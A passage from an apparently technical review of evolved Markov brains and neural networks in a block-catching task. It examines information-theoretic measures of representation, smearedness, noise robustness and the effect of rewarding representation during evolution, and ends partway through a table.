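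Marstaller and colleagues tentatively attribute the networks' lower performance to their poorer representation of the world, but they also attribute the networks' lower R to their lower performance. Both could be true, since memory and skill can build on each other during evolution, but then neither claim is independent evidence for the other.

More specifically, Marstaller and colleagues speculate that these networks have difficulty forming memories, and so representing the environment, because each node can only pass a weighted sum through tanh. They compare this to an AND gate with many inputs, whereas a gate in a Markov brain can implement any truth table.

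This is partly true. A single node of this kind can't compute XOR in one update, because no threshold on a weighted sum separates the case where exactly one input is on from the cases where neither or both are. A single Markov gate can do it, and working out a block's direction from a stored reading and a current one is a similar problem. But a network can spread the computation over several nodes and updates, and a block takes 20 steps to fall. Tanh also doesn't prevent a node from storing a bit. A node that feeds its value back to itself with a weight of 2 settles near 0.96 or −0.96 and stays there until a strong enough input switches it to the other value.

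The difficulty of forming memories also doesn't explain why R and performance were uncorrelated among these networks. It would explain why average R and average performance were both low. But the few networks that did form memories should then have had high R and high performance, which would have produced a positive correlation.

A 2018 experiment by Hintze and colleagues provides a partial test. They evolved 400 populations each of Markov brains, recurrent neural networks and LSTMs for 10,000 generations. Their recurrent networks also used weighted sums and tanh. Ten extra output nodes carried values from one update to the next, and every input connected to every output. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds a second set of stored values and operations that control what enters and leaves those values. Engineers developed it to make it easier for networks to remember.

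| Brain type | Replicates that reached perfect performance |
|---|---|
| Markov brains | 154 of 400 (38.5 per cent) |
| Recurrent neural networks | 130 of 400 (32.5 per cent) |
| LSTMs | 64 of 400 (16 per cent) |

The recurrent networks succeeded almost as often as the Markov brains. If the two types were equally likely to succeed, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. So tanh nodes are not a major obstacle to solving the task. The poor result for LSTMs is also evidence against the idea that how easily a network can remember determines whether it succeeds. However, an LSTM has four sets of weights where the recurrent network has one, and random mutation may need longer to tune them.

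The comparison with 2013 is not exact, because Hintze and colleagues changed the setting as well as the networks. Their world was 16 cells wide and 32 high, so a block took 32 steps to fall instead of 20. An agent faced 64 starting conditions, and each correct decision multiplied its fitness by 1.05 instead of 1.1. The share of perfect Markov brains rose from 9 per cent to 38.5 per cent, so the new conditions helped them too. Tanh networks came closer to matching Markov brains, with 130 perfect replicates against 154, compared with none against 18 in 2013.

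Hintze and colleagues plotted R over the generations for 30 randomly chosen lineages of each type, and R rose. But all of these lineages ended in a perfect brain, with 64 correct decisions out of 64, so the plot cannot show whether fitter brains have higher R. It does improve on the 2013 result in one respect, because Hintze and colleagues counted only the hidden nodes as M, so the motor nodes did not contribute to the rise.

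Marstaller and colleagues report, without showing the data, that in an earlier experiment the performance of networks with fixed wiring improved while R stayed roughly constant. Hintze and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network probably holds some information about its past inputs from the beginning because it is built to carry values forward, so evolution mainly has to find a way to use that information. A Markov brain must first evolve gates that store information. On this account, R rises with performance only when poor information storage limits the agent.

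This explanation fits the networks with fixed wiring better than those in the main 2013 experiment, where the random networks had no more R than the random Markov brains and average R did rise. For the networks in the main experiment, a better explanation may be that their continuous node values were converted into zeros and ones. This conversion probably lowers R by different amounts in different networks, depending on how their values happen to be distributed around zero. The ranking of the networks by R would then depend partly on chance, which would weaken any correlation between R and performance. Recalculating R for the same 200 networks with several bin widths would test this.

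### Other brains and another task

Kirkpatrick extended the comparison to genetic programming, which evolves mathematical expressions. Such an expression is usually a tree in which every node combines the results of two branches by an operation such as addition, multiplication or logical AND, and the root gives the final result. An ordinary tree has no memory, so Kirkpatrick built two versions that do. A GP-Forest has a separate tree for each hidden node and each output, and every tree can read all the sensors and all the previous hidden values. A GP-Vector brain has one tree, whose operations work on the whole list of sensor, hidden and output values. Kirkpatrick compared both with a Markov brain whose gates perform similar mathematical operations instead of looking up truth tables. All three had eight hidden nodes.

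Besides block catching, these brains faced the number-comparison task. The agent sees a number from 0 to 5 as a pattern on five sensors, where the number of active sensors gives the number shown. It has three updates to process it before a second number appears, then three more before it must indicate which number was larger. In Kirkpatrick's general description of the task, the sensors show random noise during the intervening updates. The same number can appear as different patterns. For example, any two active sensors stand for 2, which allows ten patterns. An agent therefore cannot rely on one particular sensor and has to respond to the count.

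This task requires memory more obviously than block catching does. When the second number appears, the sensors no longer show the first, and the agent cannot move to reveal it. An agent that compares the two correctly must therefore have kept some trace of the first number internally.

Kirkpatrick ran 400 replicates of 40,000 generations for each condition. The average results were as follows.

| | Performance in block catching | Performance in number comparison | R |
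|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Forest | about equal to Markov brains | highest | highest |
| Markov brains with mathematical gates | about equal to GP-Forests | middle | middle |
| GP-Vector | lowest | lowest | lowest |

R increased in all three types as they evolved. The type with the lowest R was also the worst at both tasks, which fits the idea that fitter brains have higher R. But in block catching, GP-Forests had higher R than the Markov brains and performed no better. Kirkpatrick attributes this higher R to the forests' structure, which lets them form representations easily. This resembles the suggestion about recurrent networks. These are also averages over three designs that differ in many ways, so they provide little evidence about whether fitter brains within one design have higher R.

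*Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, a 2021 preprint, later extended this work. It again evolved recurrent networks and Markov brains, each with eight memory nodes, but this time to study how brains split information among their nodes.

### Do sensors or internal states drive the motors?

When R rises, internal states carry more information about the environment, but the agent's movements don't necessarily depend more on those states. Marstaller and colleagues therefore calculated three other measures along the lines of descent.

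Predictive information is the mutual information between the sensor reading at one step and the motor command at the next:

$$I_{\text{pred}} = I(S_t:A_{t+1})$$

Here A stands for the two motor nodes. They have four joint states, so the entropy of A is at most 2 bits. Unpredicted entropy is the part of the motors' entropy that the sensor reading leaves unexplained:

$$H_{\text{unpred}} = H(A_{t+1}|S_t)$$

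It equals the motors' total entropy minus the predictive information. In a reactive agent, the current sensor reading determines the next motor command, so the unpredicted entropy is zero. If an agent moves on an internal schedule and ignores its sensors, all the entropy of its motors is unpredicted.

In Markov brains, predictive information rose early in evolution and then fell, while unpredicted entropy increased. The total entropy of the motors stayed fairly constant. So as the brains improved, their next move depended less on the sensors and more on internal states. In the neural networks, predictive information rose slightly overall, and unpredicted entropy rose less than in the Markov brains. Since both increased, the total entropy of the motors must have increased too, so the networks' movements became more varied without becoming less dependent on the sensors.

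For a deterministic brain, unpredicted entropy is closely related to R. The sensor reading and the internal states together fix the next command, so H(A_{t+1}|S_t,M_t) is zero, and

$$H_{\text{unpred}} = H(A_{t+1}|S_t) - H(A_{t+1}|S_t,M_t) = I(A_{t+1}:M_t|S_t)$$

R measures how much information the internal states provide about the environment beyond what the sensor reading provides. Unpredicted entropy uses the same formula, with the agent's next move in place of the environment.

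R and unpredicted entropy need not concern the same information. For example, a brain could have one hidden node that flips at every step and makes the agent alternate between moving left and right. Its unpredicted entropy is 1 bit, because the sensor reading doesn't help predict the next move. Its R is zero, because the flipping node is unrelated to the block. So when both measures rise together, the internal states carry more information about the block and have more influence on the motors, but that influence might come from other information in those states. Marstaller and colleagues take the trends as evidence that the internal states that encode representations drive behaviour. One would expect these trends if that were true, and they show that the evolved Markov brains are not purely reactive, but they do not show that the information about the block is what influences the motors.

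Marstaller and colleagues also raise the possibility that the motors respond to sensor readings from more than one step back. But the sensors cannot store anything, so even a delayed response has to pass through the internal nodes.

The third measure, synergistic information, compares the brain as a whole with its separate nodes:

$$SI_{\text{atom}} = I(X_t:X_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X^i_t:X^i_{t+1})$$

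X is the state of the entire brain, and Xⁱ is the state of node i. The first term is the information that the whole state carries over from one step to the next. The sum adds up the information that each node's state carries about that same node one step later.

Suppose two nodes hold independent random bits and each keeps its value. The pair's present state predicts 2 bits of its next state, and each node predicts 1 bit of its own, so the synergistic information is zero. If the nodes instead swap values at every step, the pair still predicts 2 bits, but neither node's present value predicts its own next value, so the synergistic information is 2 bits. If both nodes store copies of the same bit, the synergistic information is −1 bit, because adding the nodes' individual contributions counts that bit twice.

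Synergistic information increased in both Markov brains and neural networks and differed only marginally between them, although the Markov brains relied more on internal states and performed better. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that the measure does not reveal how well a system can memorise. The two nodes that keep their values, for example, are a perfect memory but score zero.

The maze experiment gave a different result for predictive information. An agent could sense obstacles directly, and a beacon in each doorway showed whether the next opening lay to the right. The beacon disappeared once the agent left the doorway, so using it required one bit of memory. Across the 64 runs, Edlund and colleagues found that performance had a rank correlation of 0.63 with predictive information and 0.553 with synergistic information. The best predictor, at 0.937, was a measure of integrated information,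 which quantifies how much the most integrated part of a brain does as a unit beyond what its parts do separately.

Predictive information can match performance well in a maze where much of the steering is a direct response to walls. Edlund and colleagues argue that it must eventually fail as agents rely more on memory, because if an agent steered entirely by memory, any correlation between its current sensor reading and its next move would be accidental. Yet in some of their runs with memory-using agents, predictive information still matched performance well, which they could not explain. In block catching, where a successful agent has to combine sensor readings from different times, the Markov brains' predictive information fell as expected while their performance kept improving.

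### When the environment demands more memory

If R rises because the task requires memory, tasks that require more memory should lead to more complex internal processing. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested this with four versions of block catching. The agents were three cells wide, with two sensors separated by a one-cell gap, and their Markov brains had at most four hidden nodes. Each task was run in 50 replicates of 60,000 generations.

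They used measures from integrated information theory, not R. This theory describes how the parts of a system constrain its past and future states. A "concept" is a node or group of nodes that constrains those states in a way its parts do not separately. The quantity Φ measures how much the set of concepts changes when the connections between parts of the brain are cut at the weakest point. Both measures describe how much the brain's own nodes depend on one another and do not refer to the environment, so a high value does not mean that a brain represents anything.

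| Task | Widths to catch | Widths to avoid | Average final performance | Correlation of concepts with performance | Correlation of Φ with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In Task 1, only the large block can switch on both sensors at once, so one reading can be enough to tell the sizes apart, although the agent still needs memory for direction. In Task 2, neither block can switch on both sensors, so the agent needs memory for size as well. In Task 4, the agent must combine readings from at least three time steps. Brains with a single hidden node reached 92.2 per cent in Task 1, but no more than 75 per cent in Task 2.

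The correlations in the table were calculated within lineages and averaged over the 50 replicates, so they show how closely concepts and Φ rose with performance, not whether the fitter final brains had more concepts or higher Φ. The comparison between tasks is stronger evidence. Brains in Task 4 evolved more concepts and higher Φ than those in Task 1 even though they performed worse, so better performance cannot explain the difference. In Task 1, 7 of the 13 perfect brains had a Φ of zero, so they worked without feedback between different hidden nodes. In Task 4, every brain that performed above 90 per cent had a Φ above zero.

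Albantakis and colleagues also found that in Tasks 1 and 2 the mutual information between sensors and motors peaked early and then fell, as it had in the 2013 Markov brains. They reserve the name "predictive information" for a different quantity, the mutual information between past and future states of the whole brain, which rose in all four tasks.

In a further experiment, they kept the blocks of Task 1 but disabled one of the agent's two sensors. The agent then needed a sequence of readings to determine even the size of a block. Average performance dropped to 83 per cent, but the brains evolved more concepts and higher Φ than brains with both sensors. How much memory the agent needs thus depends on its body as well as its surroundings. R also depends on the sensors. If all block positions are equally likely, removing a sensor can raise R's upper limit, H(E|S), but cannot lower it.

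## What do evolved brains represent, and in which nodes?

The R of a whole brain does not show what the information is about or which nodes hold it. To find out, Marstaller and colleagues examined the parts of one Markov brain that had evolved perfect performance.

They began with a wiring diagram, in which an arrow runs from one node to another if some gate reads the first and writes to the second. They then deleted every node that no gate writes to, because such a node stays at 0 and can have no effect. Another way to find idle nodes is a "knock-out", in which the experimenter holds a node at 0, then at 1, and checks whether performance changes. Twelve of the sixteen nodes remained: the four sensors (numbered 0 to 3 from left to right), six hidden nodes (4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 12) and the two motor nodes (14 and 15). This brain therefore solves the task with six binary hidden nodes, which have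 64 joint states.

### The rules of one perfect brain

A wiring diagram shows which nodes affect which, but not how. Because the gates are deterministic, Marstaller and colleagues could tabulate the next state for every present state. They then used a logic program to reduce the table to eight rules, one for each hidden or motor node still in use. The rules use only NOT (¬), AND (∧) and OR (∨). None of them depends on node 15, so they replace a table of 2,048 rows, one for each combination of states of the other eleven nodes.

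The shortest rule is the one for node 6. If $n_6$ is the present value of node 6 and $n_6'$ its value after the update, the rule is

$$n_6' = \lnot n_4 \land (n_0 \lor n_6)$$

When node 0, the leftmost sensor, detects a block, node 6 turns on at the next update if node 4 is off. Node 6 then stays on after the block has left the sensor, because node 6's own value appears on the right-hand side of the rule. It turns off one update after node 4 turns on. This is the simple OR memory described earlier, with a reset added.

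According to the published rules, hidden node 10 and motor node 14 also have this kind of self-connection. A brain can also store a bit by passing it around a loop of several nodes, but then no single node holds it the whole time.

The rule for node 4 shows how the brain combines a stored reading with a present one:

$$n_4' = (\lnot n_2 \land \lnot n_5) \lor (n_2 \land n_6)$$

Here the third sensor, node 2, works as a switch. When it is off, node 4 takes the opposite value to node 5, and when it is on, node 4 copies node 6. So when a block is over the third sensor, node 4 turns on only if node 6 still holds a trace of a signal from the leftmost sensor. No block is wide enough to cover both sensors at once, so the block has most likely moved to the right relative to the agent. One update later, node 4 clears node 6, which can then store a new event.

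The rules for the motor nodes are longer, but they become simple when all four sensors read zero:

$$n_{14}' = n_{10} \land n_{12} \qquad n_{15}' = n_6$$

The next move then depends only on three hidden nodes. If node 14 is the first digit of the motor command, an agent with node 6 on moves right, unless nodes 10 and 12 are both on too, in which case it stays put. So a signal that the leftmost sensor picked up earlier can still move the agent when the sensors detect nothing, as when a small block is over the gap.

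Motor node 14 also serves as memory. The rules for nodes 5, 7, 10 and 14 itself read it, so the last motor command affects the brain's next state. Marstaller and colleagues call this kinesthesia, the sense of one's own motion. An agent needs it to interpret a repeated sensor reading such as 1100. However, this brain has only partial access to its last command. If node 14 is the first digit, a 1 there means that the agent either moved left or stayed put, and only node 15, which no rule reads, distinguishes the two. In their technical introduction to Markov brains, Hintze and colleagues note that experimenters sometimes prevent this kind of feedback by setting the output nodes to 0 before each update. A brain would then have to record its moves in hidden nodes.

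### Why the design is "epistemically opaque"

Marstaller and colleagues call the brain "epistemically opaque", even with all eight of its rules written out. They take the term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys and mean that people do not understand such a design at a fundamental level. Someone can use the rules to predict every next state exactly and still not understand why a brain that follows them catches small blocks and avoids large ones.

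Node 4 illustrates the difficulty. It turns on when a block seems to have moved from the first sensor to the third, but it also turns on whenever the third sensor and node 5 are both off. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the state of node 5. Node 5 depends on the third sensor and nodes 10, 12 and 14, and those nodes depend in turn on node 7 and the remaining sensors. Following the rules backwards from node 6 soon leads to every node in the brain except node 15.

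Marstaller and colleagues add that computer scientists believe it is intractable, in general, to find the smallest logic network that behaves in a given way. This brain may therefore have a simpler version that nobody can find. Even a shorter set of rules might not help much, because the meaning of a node's value, such as node 4's, would still depend on the rest of the brain and on what the agent had just done.

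They designed R for brains like this one, because it needs only a record of states.

### Features in single nodes

Marstaller and colleagues calculated R for each of their four features in each of the six hidden nodes, along the line of descent that led to this brain. Some nodes mainly carried one feature, while others carried several. The amount of a feature that a node carried also changed over the generations. They plot the values for all six nodes but don't describe which features each node carried.

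The scale of their plots ends at 0.4 bits, so no single node's R came close to the upper limit for direction or size. The information may have been spread over several nodes. But each value is also an average over the block's whole fall, including the steps before it reached the sensors, so a node that always ended up with the correct direction would still average less than 1 bit.

These values come from one lineage out of 200. Any hidden node can take on any role, so other perfect brains probably use different nodes and may divide the features differently.

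### Information about the recent past

Internal states can carry information about how the environment was a moment ago as well as how it is now. To measure this, Marstaller and colleagues paired the present internal states with an earlier state of the environment:

$$R_{t-k} = I(E_{t-k} : M_t \,|\, S_t)$$

Here k is the number of steps back. With k = 0, this is the ordinary R. With k = 1, it measures how much the internal states add to what the present sensor reading reveals about the environment one step earlier.

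In both Markov brains and neural networks, R was larger for one time step back than for the present, and largest for two steps back. All three values rose over the course of evolution. R was smaller for three steps back, though Marstaller and colleagues do not show those data. They suggest that the peak at two steps reflects the time a brain needs to reach a decision. It takes at least two time steps to tell which way a block is moving, and the signals have to pass through the network. The agent must then act quickly to reach the right place in time.

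Delay alone would produce a similar pattern. A gate that reads a sensor writes its output one update later, so a hidden node that copies a sensor always holds the previous reading and is a better record of the environment one step back than of the present. If a second gate processes the first gate's output, the result reflects the environment two steps back. This fits Marstaller and colleagues' explanation, but it also means a peak at two steps does not show that the brains store anything for longer than signals take to pass through the gates.

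Two details of the calculation may also have raised the values for earlier steps. First, a block's size and direction stay the same throughout a trial, so for either one alone the choice of step makes no difference. The increase has to involve the features that change, left or right and sensor hit. Sensor hit adds nothing to the ordinary R, but the present reading does not determine whether a sensor was on two steps ago, so sensor hit can contribute to the value for that earlier step. Second, there is no environment two steps before a trial's first step, so the calculation presumably leaves out the first two steps. The brain has had the least time to gather information at those steps, so leaving them out raises the average.

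### What evolves and what forms during a trial

Marstaller and colleagues conclude that evolution produces the capacity to represent rather than the representations themselves, which form as the agent observes and interacts with its environment.

Node 6's rule evolved over thousands of generations and stays the same throughout an agent's life, but its value depends on the current trial. The node turns on only if a block has passed over the leftmost sensor while node 4 was off. The same brain can therefore hold information about a block moving left in one trial and a block moving right in the next.

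This conclusion follows partly from the experiment's design. Size, direction and starting column vary from trial to trial, so no genome can contain the answer in advance. If every trial begins with the brain in the same state, its internal states carry no information about the block at the first step, so R is zero. A genome can build in regularities that hold in every trial, such as blocks sliding one cell per step. R cannot measure these because something that never varies has no entropy. An evolved brain may therefore depend heavily on the blocks' constant speed without this increasing its R.

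Marstaller and colleagues show rather indirectly, from the values for earlier steps, that representations build up within a trial. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* provides a more direct comparison. In its version of the task, blocks were two, three or four cells wide, and the agent had to catch those of width three only if they were moving right. The preprint compares how much the eight memory nodes of perfect Markov brains revealed about the block over its whole fall and in the last quarter of the fall. It measures this with mutual information, without conditioning on the sensors. The nodes revealed more in the last quarter, as one would expect if information builds up during a trial.

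But even at the end, they did not fully determine many of the features. The simplest of the three brains that the preprint examines used only two of its memory nodes. Late in the fall, it reliably held only the direction in which the agent should move. Any information it may have held earlier about the block's size was gone, but the agent was already in a suitable position relative to the block and only had to keep going. So an agent can make every decision correctly without holding a full description of the block at any one time, and a measurement late in the trial can miss information that the brain needed earlier.

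### The representation matrix and smearedness

The plots for the six nodes contain the idea of a representation matrix, which Hintze and colleagues made explicit in their 2018 comparison of three brain types. The matrix has one row for each feature and one column for each hidden node. With their three features (size, location and direction) and ten hidden nodes, it has 30 entries:

$$r_{ji} = I(E_j : M_i \,|\, S)$$

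r_{ji} is the R of feature E_j in node M_i. In a brain designed by hand, one would expect each feature to be represented in a single node, with nearly all other values of r_{ji} at zero. Evolved brains depart from this pattern, and Hintze and colleagues introduced smearedness to measure by how much.

Their example is a node that holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 bits about location and 0.3 bits about size. For each pair of features, the overlap is the smaller of the two values:

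| Pair of features | Values (bits) | Overlap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and location | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction and size | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Location and size | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.3 |

The overlaps add up to 0.7, which is the node's contribution to smearedness. If the node held 1 bit about location and nothing else, its contribution would be zero. If it held a third of a bit about each feature, the contribution would be 1.

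Adding up the contributions of all the nodes gives the overlap of features within nodes:

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j>k} \min(r_{ji},\, r_{ki})$$

One can also go along the rows and compare every pair of nodes for each feature. This gives the overlap of nodes within features, which is high if many nodes carry the same feature. The two measures are easy to confuse because Hintze and colleagues swap the labels between their text and their formulas. Kirkpatrick, who later used smearedness as a target for selection, reports that the two measures broadly correlate.

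Smearedness depends on both the amount of information and how it is spread. If the node in the example held half as much information about every feature, its contribution would fall from 0.7 to 0.35, even though the proportions would be the same. Brains whose individual nodes carry more information therefore tend to score as more smeared. Dividing by the sum of all the matrix entries would remove this effect, but the published formulas do not do this.

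### Three kinds of brain under sensor noise

Hintze and colleagues wanted to know whether smearing makes a brain fragile. The question came from research on image classifiers, which had found that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Some researchers suspected that this happened because the network spread its information over all its units.

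A comparison of Markov brains, recurrent neural networks and LSTMs included only brains that had reached perfect performance, so differences in skill could not explain differences in smearedness. Markov brains were the least smeared by both versions of the measure, recurrent networks were the most smeared, and LSTMs were in between.

The three types also differed in how their matrices changed during evolution. In Markov brains, a few hidden nodes came to carry the block's direction early on. In recurrent networks, nearly all the nodes carried some information about direction, though a few sometimes carried more than the rest. In LSTMs, a few nodes carried specific information and the others carried small amounts, and the amount in each node kept changing over the generations.

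Hintze and colleagues attribute these differences to the wiring. A gate in a Markov brain reads from and writes to only a few nodes, so a mutation to the gate directly affects only those nodes. In the other two types, almost everything connects to everything else, and changing one weight affects the whole network.

To test for fragility, they added noise to the sensors. At every update, each sensor had a probability p of showing a random 0 or 1 instead of its true reading. Since a random value is right half the time, p = 0.2 corrupts about one reading in ten. They tested each brain 20 times at each noise level and averaged its performance. Performance fell least in Markov brains, more in LSTMs, and most in recurrent networks.

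So the most smeared type was also the most fragile. Hintze and colleagues plotted smearedness against robustness for all the evolved brains, but they fitted a straight line only to the averages of the three types. Even if the two properties were unrelated, the three types would rank in exactly opposite orders on them one time in six.

A larger problem is that the three types differ in much more than smearedness. Markov brains have two-valued nodes and sparse wiring, while the other two have continuous values and dense wiring. Sparse wiring could easily explain both results, because it keeps information in a few nodes and limits how far a false sensor reading can spread. Smearing would then be a harmless side effect of dense wiring.

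Comparing brains of the same type would be more informative. If smearing causes fragility, less smeared Markov brains should withstand noise better than more smeared ones, and the same should hold among recurrent networks. The plot of individual brains contains the data for this comparison, but Hintze and colleagues do not report a correlation within either type. Even if there were one, some other property, such as the number of gates, might explain both the smearing and the fragility.

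The result is about evolved networks with about ten hidden nodes on one small task. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no networks trained by deep learning, and say it was not clear to them how to solve this task with deep learning at all. They nevertheless suggest that dense representations might explain "catastrophic forgetting", a network's tendency to lose old skills when it learns new ones. They also suggest that deep convolutional networks may be the wrong systems for building embodied thinking machines, and that researchers should turn to evolved networks instead. The experiment provides no evidence for or against these opinions about the field in 2018.

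### Information that no single node holds

Every entry in the representation matrix concerns one node, so the matrix misses information that several nodes hold only in combination. Suppose a brain stores the block's direction using two nodes, A and B, and the sensor reading gives no information about direction. Three ways of storing it compare as follows:

| How the nodes store direction | R of A alone | R of B alone | R of both together | Overlap of A and B |
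|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds it, B is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B both hold a copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction is A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two nodes together hold 1 bit in every row, but the single-node values add up to 1, 2 and 0. Smearedness is highest for the two copies, where either node alone is enough. It is zero for the XOR pair, as it is when one node holds everything, even though neither XOR node is informative without the other.

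Marstaller and colleagues recognised the problem in 2013, writing that representations are generally "smeared" over several nodes and that a pair of nodes can represent more about a feature than its members do separately. They said that finding the best combination for each feature would require searching all the ways of dividing up the network, but they did not report such a search. Their conclusion that nodes most often represent features jointly therefore goes beyond the single-node values they plotted. The search would have been small for this brain, since six hidden nodes form only 63 sets.

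*Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* describes a search of this kind. It calculates how much every possible set of nodes reveals about a feature, and defines the feature's fragmentation as the size of the smallest set that reveals at least a chosen share of it. In a task where brains had to repeat bits they had seen earlier, one Markov brain that performed perfectly stored a bit as the XOR of two nodes, neither of which revealed anything about the bit alone. The preprint describes such pairs as common in evolved Markov brains.

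Markov gates compute XOR more easily than tanh nodes do, so Markov brains may be more likely to store information in a form that the representation matrix does not register. Some of their low smearedness in the 2018 comparison could therefore come from information that is spread over several nodes but that the measure counts as zero.

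## Does rewarding R help evolution find better brains?

R rises in evolving Markov brains even when selection rewards only correct decisions. R-augmentation rewards R directly, by multiplying an agent's fitness by a factor that grows with it:

$$\text{fitness} = 1.1^{\,C-I}\left(1+\frac{R}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions, so the first part is the ordinary fitness score. R_max is the theoretical maximum of R, which Kirkpatrick sets at 3 bits. The added factor is 1 when an agent's R is zero and would be 2 if R reached the maximum.

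As under ordinary selection, one more correct decision multiplies fitness by 1.21. An extra bit of R compares with this as follows:

| Change | Fitness is multiplied by | Worth in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One more correct decision | 1.21 | 1 |
| R rises from 0 to 1 bit | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| R rises from 1 to 2 bits | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| R rises from 2 to 3 bits | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| R rises from 0 to 3 bits | 2.00 | 3.6 |

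In Kirkpatrick's version of the task, an agent makes 64 decisions, and even the maximum R raises its fitness by less than four correct decisions would. An agent therefore cannot become very fit through knowledge alone. But the first bit of R adds more fitness than one correct decision, so an agent that gains that bit and gets one more decision wrong will, on average, leave more offspring than before.

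These ratios matter because the genetic algorithm selects parents in proportion to their fitness. Kirkpatrick points out that the effect may be smaller under tournament selection, where agents compete in small groups and the fittest wins regardless of its margin.

### Knowledge that comes before it is useful

Suppose a mutation creates a gate that copies the second sensor into a hidden node, and no other gate reads that node. The agent moves as before, so its performance stays the same. But its R rises immediately, because the stored reading and the current one together carry information about the block's direction. A later mutation might connect the node to a motor and improve the agent's behaviour.

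Under ordinary selection, the first of these mutations is neutral, so it survives or disappears by chance, a process called genetic drift. In a population of 100 equally fit agents, a single neutral mutant has a 37 per cent chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, and only a 1 per cent chance that its descendants eventually take over the population. R-augmentation makes the mutation beneficial. If the mutation raises R from 0.5 to 0.6 bits, fitness rises by 2.9 per cent. The chance of immediate loss hardly changes, at 36 per cent, but by the standard formula of population genetics the chance of taking over rises to between 5 and 6 per cent.

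That estimate leaves out further mutations, which can break the new gate before anything uses it. Even a gate with one input and one output takes up about ten numbers in the genome, and at the usual mutation rate each copy has a 5 per cent chance of changing at least one of them. Some of those changes are harmless, but a reward of 2.9 per cent may still be too small to preserve the gate. The mechanism should work best for mutations that add several tenths of a bit at once.

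Schossau and colleagues proposed this mechanism to remedy a general weakness of genetic algorithms. All possible genomes can be pictured as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. A population climbs whatever hill it is on and can get stuck on a low one, because reaching a higher hill would mean first going down into a valley. Where storing information makes no difference to behaviour, the landscape is flat under ordinary selection, but rewarding R makes it slope upwards. Kirkpatrick describes the process as exaptation, in which a trait evolves for one reason and later serves another.

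### Eight candidate measures

R was one of eight measures that Schossau and colleagues tried alongside performance in the fitness formula. Some, like R, came from information theory, and others described the structure of the network. Each entered the formula as a bonus factor, and each condition ran for 10,000 generations in 128 replicates.

Rewarding R along with performance produced more brains that performed perfectly than rewarding performance alone, and high performance evolved in fewer generations. Other measures also helped, but Schossau and colleagues concluded that the measure has to be well chosen.

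R could not replace performance as the target of selection. Schossau and colleagues concede that R need not track performance, and its formula does not include the agent's goals. A brain that distinguishes large blocks from small ones and then catches the large ones can have a high R and a performance of zero. Selection on R alone would not favor a brain that catches the small ones instead.

A later experiment by Kirkpatrick helps test whether any bonus would improve performance. It replaced R in the formula with smearedness, the overlap of representations across nodes or features. In 100 replicates of 20,000 generations, rewarding either high or low smearedness gave worse performance than ordinary selection in both block catching and number comparison. Rewarding R improved performance in both tasks.

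### How large is the gain?

Kirkpatrick repeated the R-augmentation experiment on a larger scale, partly in work published with Hintze, running 800 replicates of 40,000 generations in a world 16 cells wide and 34 high. Brains evolved with R-augmentation performed better on average, by a margin that would be very unlikely by chance (P = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶⁷).

With 800 replicates, however, even a small difference can produce a tiny P-value. The 20,000-generation experiment gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Ordinary selection ended at an average of 97.4 per cent correct decisions in both tasks. R-augmentation added about one percentage point in block catching and half a point in number comparison. In block catching, the average brain therefore made one wrong decision out of 64 instead of 1.7. Kirkpatrick considers faster evolution the greater benefit, since augmented populations reached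 the final level of ordinary ones much earlier.

R-augmentation improved average performance in all eight conditions Kirkpatrick tested, and each difference was statistically significant. The conditions combined a sensor gap of two or three cells with one of four pairs of block widths: 2 and 4, 1 and 5, 3 and 5, or 2 and 6. In each pair, the agent had to catch the smaller block and avoid the larger.

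### New blocks and noisy sensors

Faster evolution might have a drawback, because a brain pushed to store a lot of information about particular blocks could be worse at handling others. To check this, Kirkpatrick tested the evolved brains on blocks they had never encountered. Brains that had evolved with widths 2 and 4 were given widths 1 and 5, and vice versa. Kirkpatrick exchanged the other two pairs in the same way and left the sensor gap unchanged.

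The augmented brains did slightly better on the new blocks in three of the eight conditions, a statistically significant difference, and there was no significant difference in the other five. Three positive results out of eight are unlikely to be luck at a P-value threshold of 0.01. But the augmented brains were also better at the original task, and some of that skill would probably carry over whatever their R. Showing that R itself helps with new blocks would require comparing brains that did equally well on the old ones.

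Kirkpatrick also took brains that had evolved without noise and tested them with noisy sensors. Each sensor had up to a 20 per cent chance of showing a random value. Augmented and ordinary brains showed no consistent difference. The augmented brains had done better without noise, so if the two kinds performed equally with it, noise must have hurt the augmented ones slightly more.

When the noise was present during evolution, however, R-augmentation produced brains that performed significantly better when tested afterwards in a noise-free world (350 replicates at each noise level). Kirkpatrick suggests that R may compensate for a performance score that noise has made unreliable, or that rewarding R may favour agents that explore more of their environment and so gather more observations.

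The first explanation is plausible because R is a steadier score than performance, which could help selection identify the better brains. This advantage has little to do with knowledge. Performance is a count of 64 outcomes, and a single false reading at the wrong moment can reverse one of them. R is an average over more than 2,000 recorded time steps, so a few false readings change it only slightly. Testing the second explanation would require a comparison of how the two kinds of agent move, which Kirkpatrick does not report.

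### Which brains benefit?

Kirkpatrick tried R-augmentation on several other kinds of brain. Besides the usual truth tables, Markov brains can use probabilistic gates, gates that perform mathematical operations, neural gates that pass a weighted sum through tanh, and "NEAT gates", which apply a mathematical function to such a sum. Kirkpatrick also tried it on GP-Forests and GP-Vector brains, the two kinds built from expression trees.

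| Brain type | Generations | Effect of R-augmentation on block catching |
|---|---|---|
| Markov brains with truth tables | 40,000 | better |
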